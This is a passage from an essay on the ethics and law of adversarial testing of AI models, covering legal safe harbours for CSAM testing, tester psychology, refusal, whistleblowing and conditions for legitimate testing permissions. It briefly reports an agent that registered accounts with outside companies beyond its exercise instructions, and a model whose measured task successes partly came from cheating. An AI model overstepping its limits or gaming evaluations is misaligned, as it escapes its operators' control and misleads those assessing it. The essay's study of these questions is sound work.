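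This is a good argument for changing the law, though part of the gap can be closed without generating new images. Investigators already seize offenders' tools, and organisations that may lawfully hold those tools can study them, as happened with the adaptors in Suriyakumar and colleagues' research. A safe harbour would be most useful for what testers cannot learn from seized tools, such as whether an unreleased model has the same weakness.

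The main danger of a safe harbour is that people who collect abuse images would claim to be red-teamers. Congress could reduce this danger by protecting only organisations that register beforehand, keep records and submit to inspection. Those conditions would make the safe harbour much like the British scheme and would exclude most independent researchers.

Recent federal measures address other parts of the problem. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. Because it covers publication, it does not give testers permission to create anything. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill in 2025 that would encourage developers to screen their training data for known CSAM. Cleaner data should make a model safer, but would not prove that it cannot produce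 abuse images.

### Duties to test and promises not to sue

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those classed as posing "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. But the testing duty does not override French or German criminal law, so a company could not cite it as permission to create abuse images.

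Britain has done roughly the reverse, allowing such tests to be authorised but not requiring anyone to carry them out. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the change but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. A duty to check every image model would be reasonable if developers could meet it without generating anything illegal. Requiring them to try to generate abuse images would be much harder to justify, since they would have to create such material even when they had already found the fault another way.

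A 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act adds a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and CSAM, which applies from 2 December 2026. The Act already excluded research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. A tester who works on an unreleased model in a laboratory therefore seems to fall outside the ban, while an outsider who tests a product already on sale cannot rely on that exclusion. The Act gives neither tester a defence under national criminal law.

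Uninvited testers usually worry instead that the company will sue them or close their accounts. Some American researchers who study bias and other faults in AI systems also feared breaking a copyright law against bypassing digital locks, and asked for an exemption. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended refusing it. The office accepted that the research was valuable, but found that the main obstacles were companies' terms of service and account suspensions, which a copyright exemption would not change.

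A company can remove those obstacles itself. HackerOne, a firm that connects companies with hackers who test their systems for flaws, published a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. An organisation that adopts it promises to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The promise covers only systems the organisation owns or controls.

The same limit applies in penetration testing. In the abuse test, the developer's promise not to sue may be all the legal protection the contractor needs. In the image test, that promise is almost useless because it cannot stop the state from prosecuting.

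### Should developers test their own models?

The UK government wants to be able to authorise AI developers as well as charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). This would let a company create abuse images with its own product, in private, to find out whether the product is safe to sell.

Developers do have advantages as testers. They can examine a model before anyone outside the company has used it, retrain it the same week and check whether the fix worked. An outside body might need weeks to get access, and sending it an unreleased model creates another copy that someone could steal. Hanson argued that the defence could help a company to "design out harmful outputs". A developer that tests its own model may also be more likely to fix what it finds, which makes the test easier to justify under the reasoning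 in the earlier worked example.

On the other hand, the company wants to release the model, so it has a reason to stop testing after a reassuring result, and perhaps to describe a failure as a rare exception. Authorising developers would also put abuse images in more places, under the control of engineers who may never have worked with such material. A careless company might later claim that images found on its computers came from an authorised test.

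Companies are biased about their other tests too, but outsiders can check those results. A campaign group can quickly test a developer's claim that its chatbot never produces racist abuse, but anyone who tries to disprove a claim that an image model never produces CSAM is committing a crime unless they have a legal defence of their own. AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number" of organisations. If most of them are developers, almost nobody else will be able to lawfully test some of the industry's most important safety claims.

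Testing before release also has limits, whoever does it. AISI warns that checks on a base model cannot fully prevent misuse, because offenders adapt models they can download and run themselves. A developer could truthfully report that its model had passed, then publish it in a form that someone could retrain within days. The company should therefore not be able to present an authorisation to customers as a certificate.

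It would be better to divide the work between the developer and an authorised child-protection body. The developer can check the training data, test its filters with the image model disconnected, and use detection methods that create no pictures. If serious doubt remains that only an image could settle, the outside body could run that part of the test on the developer's computers. It would keep the record and give the developer a description of the fault. This would be slower than leaving everything to the company, but it would give the public a reason to believe the result, and engineers would not have to look at the images. If the government does authorise developers to generate images themselves, it should at least permit an independent body to repeat the tests.

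### What legal permission adds

Authorisation keeps testers out of prison and also strengthens their moral position. Wendel's argument about lawyers suggests that Parliament has a much better claim than any red-teamer to decide whether anyone may make an abuse image to prevent others from being made. Parliament can also require records, name an official who must answer for the decision, and punish testers who exceed their limits. A tester working under such rules has a moral advantage over an equally careful person who decided alone, because the people at risk have some way to object.

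Unauthorised testers also weaken the ban on making abuse images, which is easier to enforce if nobody can escape it by saying they meant well. Even if one conscientious person could break the ban without hurting anyone, she would be claiming an exception that she would not want strangers to claim.

But neither Parliament nor a software company can consent on behalf of a child whose face appears in the output. If an authorised tester's first image establishes the fault, producing another 499 may be lawful and still wrong. The biologist may likewise have a reasonable excuse under terrorism law for holding her records, and still wrong the public by leaving them on an unencrypted laptop.

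Some unlawful tests are defensible, particularly when they only breach a contract. Suppose a company's terms of service forbid adversarial testing of its chatbot, and a researcher poses as a suicidal teenager to see whether the chatbot encourages self-harm. She has broken her agreement with the company, but if she kept the test small, took care not to waste a moderator's time and reported what she found, it is hard to see what the company could fairly complain about, since it has no legitimate interest in hiding the fault.

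An unlawful image test is much harder to defend on the same grounds. The ban protects children, not a company's reputation. Other methods can often reveal the fault, and a tester who believes they cannot can apply for authorisation or campaign to change the law. If authorisation is wrongly refused, a dangerous model might reach the public, but the tester could still report their suspicion to the developer, Ofcom or the police without making the image.

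## How does the role affect testers' judgement and conscience?

A tester who thinks that breaking a rule would be justified is relying on her own judgement, and the job may have affected it. All day she does things that would look bad if anyone else did them, and her employer tells her that they make the public safer. She may become too lenient with herself, and may also feel guilty about work that wronged nobody.

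Psychologists have looked for this kind of leniency in laboratory experiments with students, bankers and volunteers. None of the best-known experiments involved AI testers, so the results suggest what could go wrong in AI testing but not how often it does.

### Good deeds as an excuse

Moral licensing is the idea that people who have just done something good feel freer to do something bad. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the founding experiments in 2001. *Revisiting moral licensing* (Chambers, 2023) describes one in which participants chose someone for an imaginary job. Those who had picked a Black woman were later more willing to prefer a white man for a second job than those who had no chance to pick her. The usual explanation is that the first choice reassured them that they were not prejudiced. One reviewer of a planned replication objected that the original experiment never checked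 whether participants had come to see their second choice differently.

If moral licensing is real, a contractor who has spent the morning making a chatbot less racist might feel that nobody could accuse her of racism, and become careless about what she writes in the afternoon.

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants. It estimated that people who had done a good deed then behaved worse than people who had not, by an average of 0.31 standard deviations (d = 0.31). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the first group would behave worse than one from the second about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if good deeds made no difference.

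The true effect is probably smaller. Blanken and her co-authors found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that experiments that found no effect often went unpublished. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this with two methods. One gave an effect of −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the other gave 0.18. They thought the first estimate might be too low and the second too high. They also describe three large attempts to reproduce the effect, of which two, with 801 and 1,274 participants, found no sign of it, and the largest, with 3,134, found an effect of 0.15.

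Moral licensing may depend on whether other people are watching. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues combined 115 experiments and found a much larger effect when others observed the participants (0.65) than when nobody did (0.13). After they corrected for publication bias, the evidence for licensing under observation was still moderately good. This suggests that people use good deeds partly to excuse their behaviour to others. So in a testing team, the greater danger may be that colleagues fail to question a request for sexual or violent material because it comes from someone known for caring about safety.

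Whether a good deed requires sacrifice may also affect licensing. Donnelly's (2024) slide presentation *Moral Licensing* cites research in which good deeds that required no sacrifice led to licensing, while deeds that did require it led people to keep behaving well, but it adds that the difference is not well understood. A tester who finds the work hard might therefore be less prone to licensing than one who finds it easy, though an employer would be unwise to count on it.

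### Bankers and electric shocks

A role might also affect people by reminding them how others in the same job behave. In 2014 Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal reported an experiment with 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked some about their work and the others about their leisure time. Each employee then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, knowing which side could win money, up to $200 in all. Those asked about leisure reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, about what chance would produce. Those asked about banking reported 58.2%, so some of them must have lied. People from other industries did not become less honest when the researchers reminded them of their jobs.

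Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific and reported in 2019 that thinking about work had not made them significantly less honest. Cohn and his colleagues replied that banks with something to hide might have declined to take part. The effect may also vary from bank to bank. If so, being a red-teamer would have no fixed effect on honesty, and much would depend on whether the team admires people who collect the most shocking outputs or people who find the fault while producing as few as possible.

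Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are closer to safety testing, because the participants thought they were helping with research. An experimenter told each participant to give a man in another room a stronger electric shock each time the man made a mistake in a memory task. The shocks were fake, but nobody told the participants. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 people continued to the highest voltage. Milgram concluded that people who obey an authority stop seeing themselves as responsible.

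Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think that Milgram's participants kept giving shocks because they identified with science and believed the experiment was worthwhile. They point out that direct orders worked badly. Participants were more likely to continue when the experimenter said the experiment required it than when he told them they had no choice. Afterwards, many wrote that they were glad to have contributed to research, but Milgram's team had by then explained to them how valuable the study was, which weakens those comments as evidence. Some participants had also suspected the shocks were not real.

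If Haslam and Reicher are right, a committed tester may be in more danger of doing wrong than a reluctant one. A contractor whose manager bullies her into an image test knows something is wrong. A researcher who believes AI could kill millions may need no bullying, and may think anyone who asks how a test affects outsiders has failed to understand the stakes. The Zurich researchers who deceived Reddit users also said their subject was too important not to study.

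### How people quiet their consciences

People normally refrain from doing what they think is wrong partly because they expect to feel bad afterwards. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people avoid condemning themselves. In his account, someone can keep her standards and still break them if she describes her actions so that the standards don't seem to apply. He identified eight ways of doing this, and a tester could plausibly use any of them.

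| Mechanism | What a tester might tell herself |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | "This protects children." |
| Euphemistic labelling | "I only generated some content." |
| Advantageous comparison | "Real attackers do far worse." |
| Displacing responsibility | "The protocol called for it." |
| Spreading responsibility | "Twenty of us worked on that run." |
| Minimising consequences | "Nobody will ever read the log." |
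| Dehumanising the victim | "It's just a face from the training data." |
| Blaming the victim | "They should have had a better password." |

In 1975 Bandura and two colleagues had students give what they thought were electric shocks to people who made poor decisions. The students chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility with others and when they had overheard an assistant describe those people as animals.

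Every remark in the table could also be true. A test may protect children, and hardly anyone will read a well-guarded log. A thought can be comforting without being self-deception, so the table is mainly useful for showing a tester which claims to check. For instance, she can find out who has access to the log.

Some tools for testers seem designed to give this kind of comfort. In *AURA* (2024), Zhang, Amores and colleagues interviewed a red-teamer who liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it let them think, "I didn't come up with this". That thought does no harm in the abuse test and may spare the contractor some distress, but it would be dangerous in the image test, because the child in the picture is wronged just as much whoever wrote the prompt.

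Becoming hardened to harmful material could also cloud a tester's judgement. One person said this of their own judgement to Zhang and colleagues, but that person seems to have been a content moderator (someone who removes harmful posts from websites), not a tester.

Employers can influence testers' judgement more directly. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Development was usually complete by the time they began testing, so serious findings meant expensive changes. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the defending team should be allowed to win, because that would save trouble later. Another interviewee said that managers first thought some fabricated disaster news might be useful for publicity, but became furious and ordered the attacks to stop when they saw how serious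 the weakness was. Ren and colleagues did not measure how common such pressure was, but their interviews show that employers can press testers to go easy on a product.

### Playing the villain

A red-teamer may have to imagine being a sex trafficker to find out whether a chatbot will help one. Gillespie and colleagues quote a tester who suggested a motto for the profession: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." They worry that testers who cannot keep the persona separate from themselves will suffer guilt, or a loss of self like that of some undercover police officers.

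Testers may suffer moral injury, lasting distress from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Soldiers and doctors can suffer from it too. Because the definition depends on the person's own beliefs, someone can have a moral injury without having done anything wrong.

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) compare red-teamers with actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators. Some actors who played seriously ill patients for medical students began to feel the symptoms themselves, and moderators have adopted the fringe beliefs they were screening. Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from these professions. Actors "de-role" after a performance by doing something that reminds them who they are, and red-teamers could do the same by using a separate username for attacks and logging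 out of it at the end of a shift. Managers could vary testers' assignments, as is done for social workers, and employ former testers who would recognise signs of distress.

These suggestions are sensible and easy to adopt, but the argument for them rests mostly on analogy. Actors speak their lines aloud, often for months, while a red-teamer may type a cruel sentence and move on. Pendse and colleagues also cite studies that found more psychological problems among soldiers who had killed and among slaughterhouse workers, but those people really did kill. The most relevant experiment they cite is a virtual-reality version of Milgram's. Participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave shocks to a woman they knew to be computer-generated, and weaker signs when she communicated only by text. Knowing that a victim isn't real therefore doesn't remove all discomfort. But the experiment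 did not show that the discomfort lasts, and the woman seemed to suffer, whereas a chatbot that produces a racist tirade usually doesn't.

Moderators are a better comparison, because they read much of the same material. Some have developed post-traumatic stress disorder and sued their employers. Gillespie and colleagues conclude from the industry's slow response that employers should not assume testers are well because they haven't asked for help. When nobody used the therapists on call at the 2023 DEF CON event, the organisers took this as a sign that the event had been safe, but volunteers may not have wanted to be seen walking over to one.

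### What testers report

Zhang and colleagues have some of the most direct evidence. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 67 people who worked with harmful content and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming, and most of them also did other content work.

The interviews support the worry about personas. One tester described immersing themselves in white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk. Zhang and colleagues also found that testers could feel worse about themselves the better they were at getting a model to produce harmful outputs.

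The survey is less alarming. Respondents rated their sleep between fair and good on average, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Red-teamers typically spent 15 hours a week with the material, while most respondents spent 30 to 40. One respondent described the work as "scarring" their brain for money, but Zhang and colleagues do not say whether this person was a tester. Pendse and colleagues say that red-teamers experience nightmares, hypervigilance and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, based partly on this research. Some testers may well have all of these, but the survey included only nine testers, too few to show how many do.

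During Anthropic's 2022 exercise, Ganguli and colleagues also surveyed workers' wellbeing when reviewing other people's conversations, rather than when red-teaming, though people sometimes cite the survey as evidence that red-teamers enjoyed their work. Fifteen people gave 49 responses, with average ratings of 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for feeling ashamed on a scale from 0 to 4. One wrote that the tasks were "so fun". The researchers sent the survey through a chat channel they shared with the workers, who may have wanted to seem cheerful, and asked only how they felt just after the task.

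Other developers asked people who were attacking a model how the task affected them. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports two pilot exercises with 120 people in total. Seven said the task had affected them less than similar tasks without harmful language, seven said about the same, and the rest did not think they had seen any harmful language. These results are reassuring about the pilots but provide little evidence about testers who succeed in eliciting it. By contrast, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that 62.3% of people who rated toxic text found it worse for their wellbeing than similar work, counting the most negative answer each person gave.

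The work probably harms some testers and hardly troubles others, but nobody knows the proportions. Employers don't need to know them before offering inexpensive precautions. The evidence doesn't support claims that red-teaming traumatises people in general or that it is perfectly safe.

### Guilt after a justified test

A tester who has done nothing wrong may still feel guilty. Her guilt could be mistaken, but it could also be appropriate, because even justified acts sometimes leave a moral remainder, which is something a person still owes or rightly regrets after harming or wronging someone.

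Michael Walzer defended this possibility in his 1973 article "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands". He imagined a political leader who believes that torture is wrong even when it is useful. The leader nevertheless orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city, in order to save the people inside. Walzer thought that the leader might be right to give the order and would still be guilty of a wrong. He also thought that the leader shows he is a moral person by knowing that his hands are dirty.

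Many philosophers find this contradictory. If the leader did what he ought to have done, they say, he has nothing to feel guilty about. A utilitarian might add that guilt about torture is still useful, since leaders who don't feel it will order torture too often. Walzer replied that the more fully people accept this explanation, the less guilt they will feel, because it is hard to feel guilty while believing one did nothing wrong.

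Bernard Williams described a feeling that is easier to accept, which he called agent-regret. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel worse than any bystander. His friends will rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, but they would think less of him if he shrugged and drove on. Agent-regret involves no belief that one acted wrongly, but it often brings a wish to make amends.

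The contractor in the abuse test has no reason to feel guilty, because the people she writes slurs about are invented and she has no victim. If she still goes home feeling dirty, that is understandable and probably does her credit, and she may need a shorter shift or somebody to talk to.

The biologist has put strangers at a small risk, but she has little to regret if the test makes each of them safer overall and she keeps her records secure. The researcher in the agent test is like the lorry driver if she checked the network properly and it failed anyway. If she didn't check it, she is right to feel guilty.

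Walzer's argument fits the image test best. Suppose a tester has legal authority, no other method will work, and the resulting picture resembles a real child. Even if the test was the best available choice, the child has been used in a way that nobody should be, and the tester is right to be troubled. She can destroy the image and make sure the developer fixes the fault. It is not obvious whether she should tell the family, who have a claim to know but could be badly hurt by finding out.

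Guilt can also be an early warning. A tester who feels uneasy may have noticed a problem the protocol doesn't address, such as being told to keep going after the result was clear. She should find out what is bothering her before trying to get rid of the feeling.

Williams gave another reason to value such feelings in an essay on politics, where he argued that people who are reluctant to do disagreeable things even when necessary are the most likely to refuse when it is unnecessary. An employer who selects testers for not minding, or trains them not to mind, may lose that protection. Pendse and colleagues recommend teaching red-teamers to see their work as "bearing witness" to the harm that AI could do, or as a healthy expression of playfulness and disregard for authority. That could help the contractor in the abuse test a great deal, but it would equally comfort a tester who had made five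 hundred needless abuse images, and Bandura would probably have called it moral justification. It would be better to reduce the amount of harmful material that testers see and to let them question whether a test is needed.

### Refusing a test

A tester who is morally permitted to run a test is also free not to run it. Her contract may oblige her to do the work, but she owes that duty to her employer, and it cannot require her to wrong anyone else. She must refuse to start an agent test if she knows that nobody has checked the network, and she must refuse an image test that involves a real child's photograph.

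She may also refuse acceptable tests. A Black contractor could reasonably decline to spend a week eliciting racist abuse, even if her employer thinks her experience would make her good at it. A red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that teams need people from different backgrounds, but that repeatedly seeing offensive material about one's own group can have lasting effects. If only one person has the knowledge to run an urgent biology test, that person has a stronger reason to agree, as a doctor on a plane does when a passenger falls ill. The employer would still have to make the work as safe as possible and train a second person before the next test.

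A tester who objects to a test on grounds of conscience should say so rather than secretly go easy on the model. Doctors who refuse a procedure for this reason generally have to tell the patient, so that the patient can go elsewhere. Similarly, a tester should tell her employer clearly that she refuses, or state in her report which harms she did not test.

A tester's freedom to refuse depends heavily on how she is employed. Ganguli and colleagues let crowdworkers choose their topics and gave reviewers a preview so that they could skip upsetting conversations. They paid reviewers by the hour because trust-and-safety specialists had warned them that quotas add to the stress of the work. But they paid many of the people attacking the chatbot between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so anyone who took a break earned less. Workers in Zhang and colleagues' research also felt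 pressure to work long hours because managers measured the time they worked or the amount they reviewed. These workers preferred measures that accounted for the severity of the material.

A right to refuse can also push the work onto people with less power. An engineer told Ren and colleagues that men on her team had at first done most of the testing for AI-generated pornography. Men who objected moved to other work or left. Managers thought women were more "stable" and less likely to quit, and gradually gave the work to them. In another organisation, the whole red team was four part-time interns. An employer who wants refusals to be fair should limit how much of the worst material anyone has to see, and make sure that people who decline it don't lose pay or prospects.

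Testers may also worry about their colleagues. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees felt that they were contributing to their own team's mental harm. Another said that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Leaving that responsibility to testers is a poor arrangement when the company chooses the material and the deadline.

### Speaking out

A tester can refuse to take part in a bad test, but refusing doesn't warn anyone else. The philosopher Richard De George argued that an employee may go public about a dangerous product if it threatens serious harm, she has told her supervisor, and she has tried the other channels inside the company. He thought she has a duty to do so only if she also has evidence that would convince an impartial person and good reason to think going public would prevent the harm.

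Michael Davis objected that real whistleblowers seldom prevent much harm, because it has often already happened. He thought their duty comes from complicity, since their own work has contributed to a wrong and would go on contributing if they kept quiet. Some testers are in this position. If a company announces that experts have tested its model and found it safe, and the biologist knows the company ignored her most serious finding, it is using her work to mislead people. She has a stronger reason to object than a colleague in accounts who only heard about it.

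De George's condition about internal channels makes sense when someone inside is willing to listen. One engineer told Ren and colleagues that her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry on AI safety, because regulators would go after the least compliant. A tester there would have little reason to spend months appealing to management. She could go to a regulator before going to the press. She shouldn't include hazardous answers with her complaint, because she can show that the company ignored a warning about biological risks without disclosing them.

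Confidentiality agreements make all this harder. Companies and the public both have a legitimate interest in keeping unfixed weaknesses secret. A company has a much weaker claim to secrecy about a team's working conditions or warnings it ignored. Pendse and colleagues suggest that agreements covering weaknesses may still let testers discuss their feelings with testers at other companies, but crowdworkers are unlikely to hire a lawyer to check what their agreements allow.

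The law protects some testers more than others. In Britain, a contract cannot stop a worker from making a disclosure protected by whistleblowing law, and "worker" legally includes some agency staff and contractors. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. It could cover the biologist if the developer employs her directly, but an outside contractor who ran the same test might have no protection under it. A volunteer at a public event has no job to lose, but may have no record of the test and nobody at the company who will respond to her.

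These differences affect how much blame a tester deserves for staying silent. A senior researcher with savings and a legal right to complain has little excuse for saying nothing about a test that endangers outsiders. An intern might raise the problem once, get no answer, and then keep quiet because she needs a reference. She could have done more, but her managers deserve most of the blame.

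## What separates a legitimate permission from a self-serving exemption?

A tester deciding whether to refuse a test needs some way to tell a justified test from one that mainly benefits her employer. A claim to a permission is self-serving when nothing supports it except the claimant's own gain. A test can therefore benefit the employer and still be justified, just as a surgeon can earn money from an operation that the patient badly needs.

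The arguments and precedents discussed so far suggest seven conditions for a legitimate permission. This list is a synthesis, not an established code, and others might reasonably divide the conditions differently.

| Condition | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The test looks for a real fault, and somebody can act on the finding. | Luban's four steps, and Applbaum's demand that narrow efforts add up to something good |
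| The harmful output is necessary, and the risk is proportionate. | The law on undercover policing |
| Somebody fixes the limits in advance. | Rules of engagement in penetration testing |
| Authorisation does not come only from those who profit. | Biodefence, where governments and scientists judged their own work |
| The claimant could defend the permission openly to the people at risk. | Kant, Rawls and Sissela Bok on publicity |
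| The claimant would grant it to rivals and outsiders with equal skill and safeguards. | The principle that like cases deserve like treatment |
| Somebody keeps records, reviews them and can punish abuse, and the work stops when a condition fails. | The Special Demonstration Squad, which carried on for decades after its first task was over |

### Before anyone types a prompt

*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, a paper from the small research organisation tairc, recommends starting with the decision a test will inform and naming the person who will make it. If the biologist's employer can't name a decision her results might change, she has no reason to produce a dangerous answer.

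The essay borrows the idea of written limits from a 2008 guide to security testing by the US standards agency NIST. For an AI test, the limits would cover the exact version of the model, the tools connected to it, and whether testers may open accounts or keep outputs. Testers can be as inventive as they like within these limits. tairc also recommends that the plan name someone who can stop the test, and that it specify whether testers may keep exploring after they have confirmed a severe fault, so that the decision is not left to whoever is running the test.

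Written limits can still have gaps. In the British exercise that went wrong in July 2026, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. But according to OpenAI (2026), nobody had told the agents how they could use the open internet, and one of them registered accounts with outside companies. It would have been safer to forbid contact with everything outside the exercise except a short list of approved sites.

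### Who gives the permission

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, has criticised the usual arrangement, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Hiring an outsider doesn't automatically solve this because, as tairc points out, it also matters who chose the evaluators, who pays them and who controls what they publish. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have no uniform rules and much less power than the companies they assess.

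Tests on a company's own systems always need the company's permission. If a test could hurt other people, someone with no stake in the product should also have to agree to it. That person might work for the same organisation. For example, NIST's Research Protections Office reviewed the plans for the agency's pilot with 51 red-teamers in the winter of 2024 to 2025. Such a reviewer is harder to find in a company whose employees all own shares in it.

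### Could the permission be public?

Kant wrote in 1795 that actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle someone acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that a maxim that fails this test is wrong, but one that passes might be wrong for some other reason. Rawls later held that people must be able to accept principles of justice knowing that everyone else would know them too. Sissela Bok made the idea more practical in her 1978 book *Lying*. She thought people tempted to lie should consider whether they could defend the lie to reasonable people in general, including those they would deceive, and not just to friends and colleagues, who tend to share their biases.

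A lot depends on how generally one describes the maxim. Police can announce that they carry out surprise raids on the mafia, even though announcing the date of a raid would ruin it. Similarly, the biologist's employer can publish a policy of creating dangerous answers when safer tests leave real doubt, and explain who approves them and how it stores them, without her publishing the most dangerous answers themselves. But almost anything could pass under a maxim as vague as "we do what safety requires", so the description should be specific enough for a person at risk to know what might happen to her.

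A plan is also not obviously unjust merely because publicity would ruin it. Luban suggests that this is a bad sign only if the plan would fail at least partly for morally good reasons. If a company announced that its agents would practise on strangers' servers, the owners would rightly object and try to stop it. If it announced that contractors were eliciting racist abuse to train a filter, a misleading headline might embarrass it into stopping, but that wouldn't show that the work was wrong.

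Another weakness of Kant's examples is that power can make a policy safe to announce. He thought a ruler with irresistible power could announce that he would execute rebels, since the announcement wouldn't hinder him. A company that nobody could stop might announce almost anything for the same reason. So a tester must be able to announce the policy and still carry it out, and the people at risk must also have a reason to accept it, as Applbaum requires.

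The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought it could be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, and that people should keep this doctrine fairly quiet too. A safety researcher might follow him and argue that the public would panic about biology tests and ban them, and that more people would die as a result. This could be true in a particular case, but outsiders could not tell such a programme from one that was secret because it was shabby, and nobody could correct the researchers if they had misjudged the danger. Brad Hooker, who bases morality on the rules with the best consequences, replies to Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer in *Publicity in morality* (2010) and defends the requirement that moral rules be fit for public acknowledgement.

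Testers have not agreed on how much to publish. Canadian government guidance, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, favours as much transparency as possible by default. Feffer and colleagues will notify the developers of the five models they attacked before releasing any of their private collection of replies. Wan and colleagues plan to release theirs for research use, with a content warning. A warning is enough for replies that are merely offensive, but it would not stop someone looking for harmful instructions.

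### Would the claimant grant it to others?

Suppose a company attacks its own chatbot to test its safety but threatens to sue outsiders who do the same thing just as carefully. Safety can't be its whole reason for the threats, because the outsiders' findings would also make the chatbot safer. If the company can't tell which outsiders are careful, it should offer them a way to show that they are.

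The same test applies to rivals. If a laboratory's agents break into a stranger's server, the laboratory might call it an unfortunate accident in important research. It should consider whether it would accept that explanation from a competitor whose agents had broken into its own servers.

This condition concerns only people with the same skill and safeguards, so it doesn't require that everybody could do the same. Sidgwick observed that celibacy would be disastrous if everyone practised it, yet it is permissible to remain celibate because most others don't want to. A biologist can consistently think that she may run a hazardous test but her neighbour may not, if the neighbour would keep the answers on a family laptop.

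### Which conditions catch a self-serving claim

A company that cared only about profit would still want to meet some of these conditions. It would want secure records because a leak would be embarrassing, and clear limits because lawsuits are expensive. It might well avoid needless outputs to save money. These precautions improve a test and are worth insisting on, but they are weak evidence of the company's motives for running it.

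A company seeking a self-serving exemption would be reluctant to publish its policy, invite its rivals' testers in, promise to delay a release if the results were bad, or let an outsider refuse a test, so these conditions help to expose it. Keeping a log helps the company to repeat the test, but it helps to catch abuse only if an independent reviewer can demand to see it.

Failing a condition doesn't prove bad faith. A two-person charity may have no independent reviewer because it can't afford one. But it is hard to find an innocent explanation when a rich company has met every condition except the ones that might prevent a release.

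### What existing codes cover

Most published guidance for AI testers is about getting accurate results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state what claim a test supports and check for cheating, refusals and faulty tasks. Such checks can change a result substantially. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the figure fell to about 6 hours once reviewers discounted successes that came from cheating. NAAIMES (2026), a document from an international network of government AI bodies, covers evaluation from choosing objectives to debugging code. OpenAI's playbook does not address when a dangerous output is justified, so a tester could follow it perfectly while running a test that she should never have started.

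*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) comes closer to the seven conditions. It reports that AI red teams often lack explicit ways of holding anyone accountable, and recommends that they copy computer security, where the red team and its host have duties to each other. The host gives reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith, and red lines protect against incidental losses. Computer security also has codes of conduct for its practitioners, one of which drew contributions from nearly 1,400 professionals, according to MSP Channel's *ISC2 launch a global code of conduct for cybersecurity professionals*. Since the break-ins of 2026, the testing contractor Irregular has used its *Addressing Recent Incidents* to announce a white paper on running hacking tests securely.

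*The ACM Code of Ethics*, from an international society of computing professionals, is broader. It commits them to serving the public good and provides a basis for dealing with violations, though the society cannot expel a tester who never joined. It also requires people to be open about conflicts of interest, which fits the condition on authorisation. The version that Simon Fraser University reproduces allows access to computers "only when authorized or when compelled by the public good". The public-good exception is sensible for somebody who has to shut down a malfunctioning machine. But almost any tester could claim to serve the public good, so the publicity and symmetry tests are especially useful when someone relies on it.

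### Verdicts on the four cases

The abuse test is permissible. The contractor is looking for a fault that the developer can fix, she needs only a few hundred tirades, and her instructions can limit the targets to invented people. The developer's authorisation is enough on its own because no outsider is at risk. She could explain the work to the groups whom the abuse demeans, who have good reason to want the fault fixed. The log lets someone check what she did and tell her when to stop. The developer should allow careful outsiders to run the same test, and if it refuses, the refusal is probably self-serving. Her own test would still be permissible, because the fault would lie with the developer.

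The biology test is permissible only under conditions that many companies might not meet. The result must be able to change who gets access to the model, so the biologist should not make the records if her employer has already decided to release it whatever she finds. Tests with harmless stand-ins must also have left real doubt. Before she starts, somebody should decide how many dangerous answers she may keep and for how long. Because strangers bear the risk, somebody who doesn't profit from the release should approve those limits and be able to inspect what she kept. The biologist can then defend the policy publicly without revealing any answers, and she should be glad if equally careful rivals test their models too.

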